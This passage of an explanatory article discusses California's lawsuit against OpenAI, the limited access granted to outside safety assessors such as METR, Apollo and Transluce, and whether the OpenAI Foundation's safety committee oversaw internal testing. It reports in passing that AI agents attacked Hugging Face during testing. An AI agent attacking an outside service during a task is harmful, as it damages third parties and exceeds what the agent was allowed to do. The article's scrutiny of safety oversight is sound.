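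Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied that the assessors would have "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Another spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said assessors can ask to interview people it has not approved in advance.

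The critics are right about the pledge, since an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues, could not read Slack and had to leave after six weeks would not have an ordinary employee's access. But no law required OpenAI to admit anyone. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who called METR's role extremely narrow, still considers the four projects a reasonable first step. Their main weakness as a check on governance is that they examine models and technical safeguards, and thezvi notes that none tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce may come closest in early 2027, when it expects to learn how test results influence decisions to release a model.

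Bonta isn't bound by the assessors' contracts, so he could subpoena Apollo for evidence that OpenAI had asked it to redact, or for notes from an interview it could not publish. Such subpoenas might make OpenAI more cautious about what it shows the assessors, but Bonta can use them if he suspects that a published report leaves out something important.

### The Foundation's part

The OpenAI Foundation is the first defendant named in the complaint, but its directors have had almost no visible role in the dispute. The company's spokespeople have answered the state, and its managers have presented the assessors. OpenAI does not appear to have answered the campaigners' questions about what part the Safety and Security Committee played in the events before the attack, or said whether the committee ordered any of the repairs.

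One possible explanation is that the committee had concentrated on decisions to release models. The agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and at least one of the models they ran on had not yet been released. If the committee reviewed each model only shortly before launch, it could have done those reviews well and still missed the danger. It can also require safety measures, but the public doesn't know whether it had used its powers to supervise internal testing.

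The state could get answers to these questions through the lawsuit even without a charity claim. Because the Foundation is a party, the state can demand its board papers and question its directors under oath. Bonta alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly", so what the directors knew is relevant. OpenAI could object that the case is about the company's testing, not the charity's supervision, and it could withhold legal advice as privileged. It could also settle before the state obtains the committee's minutes or makes them public.
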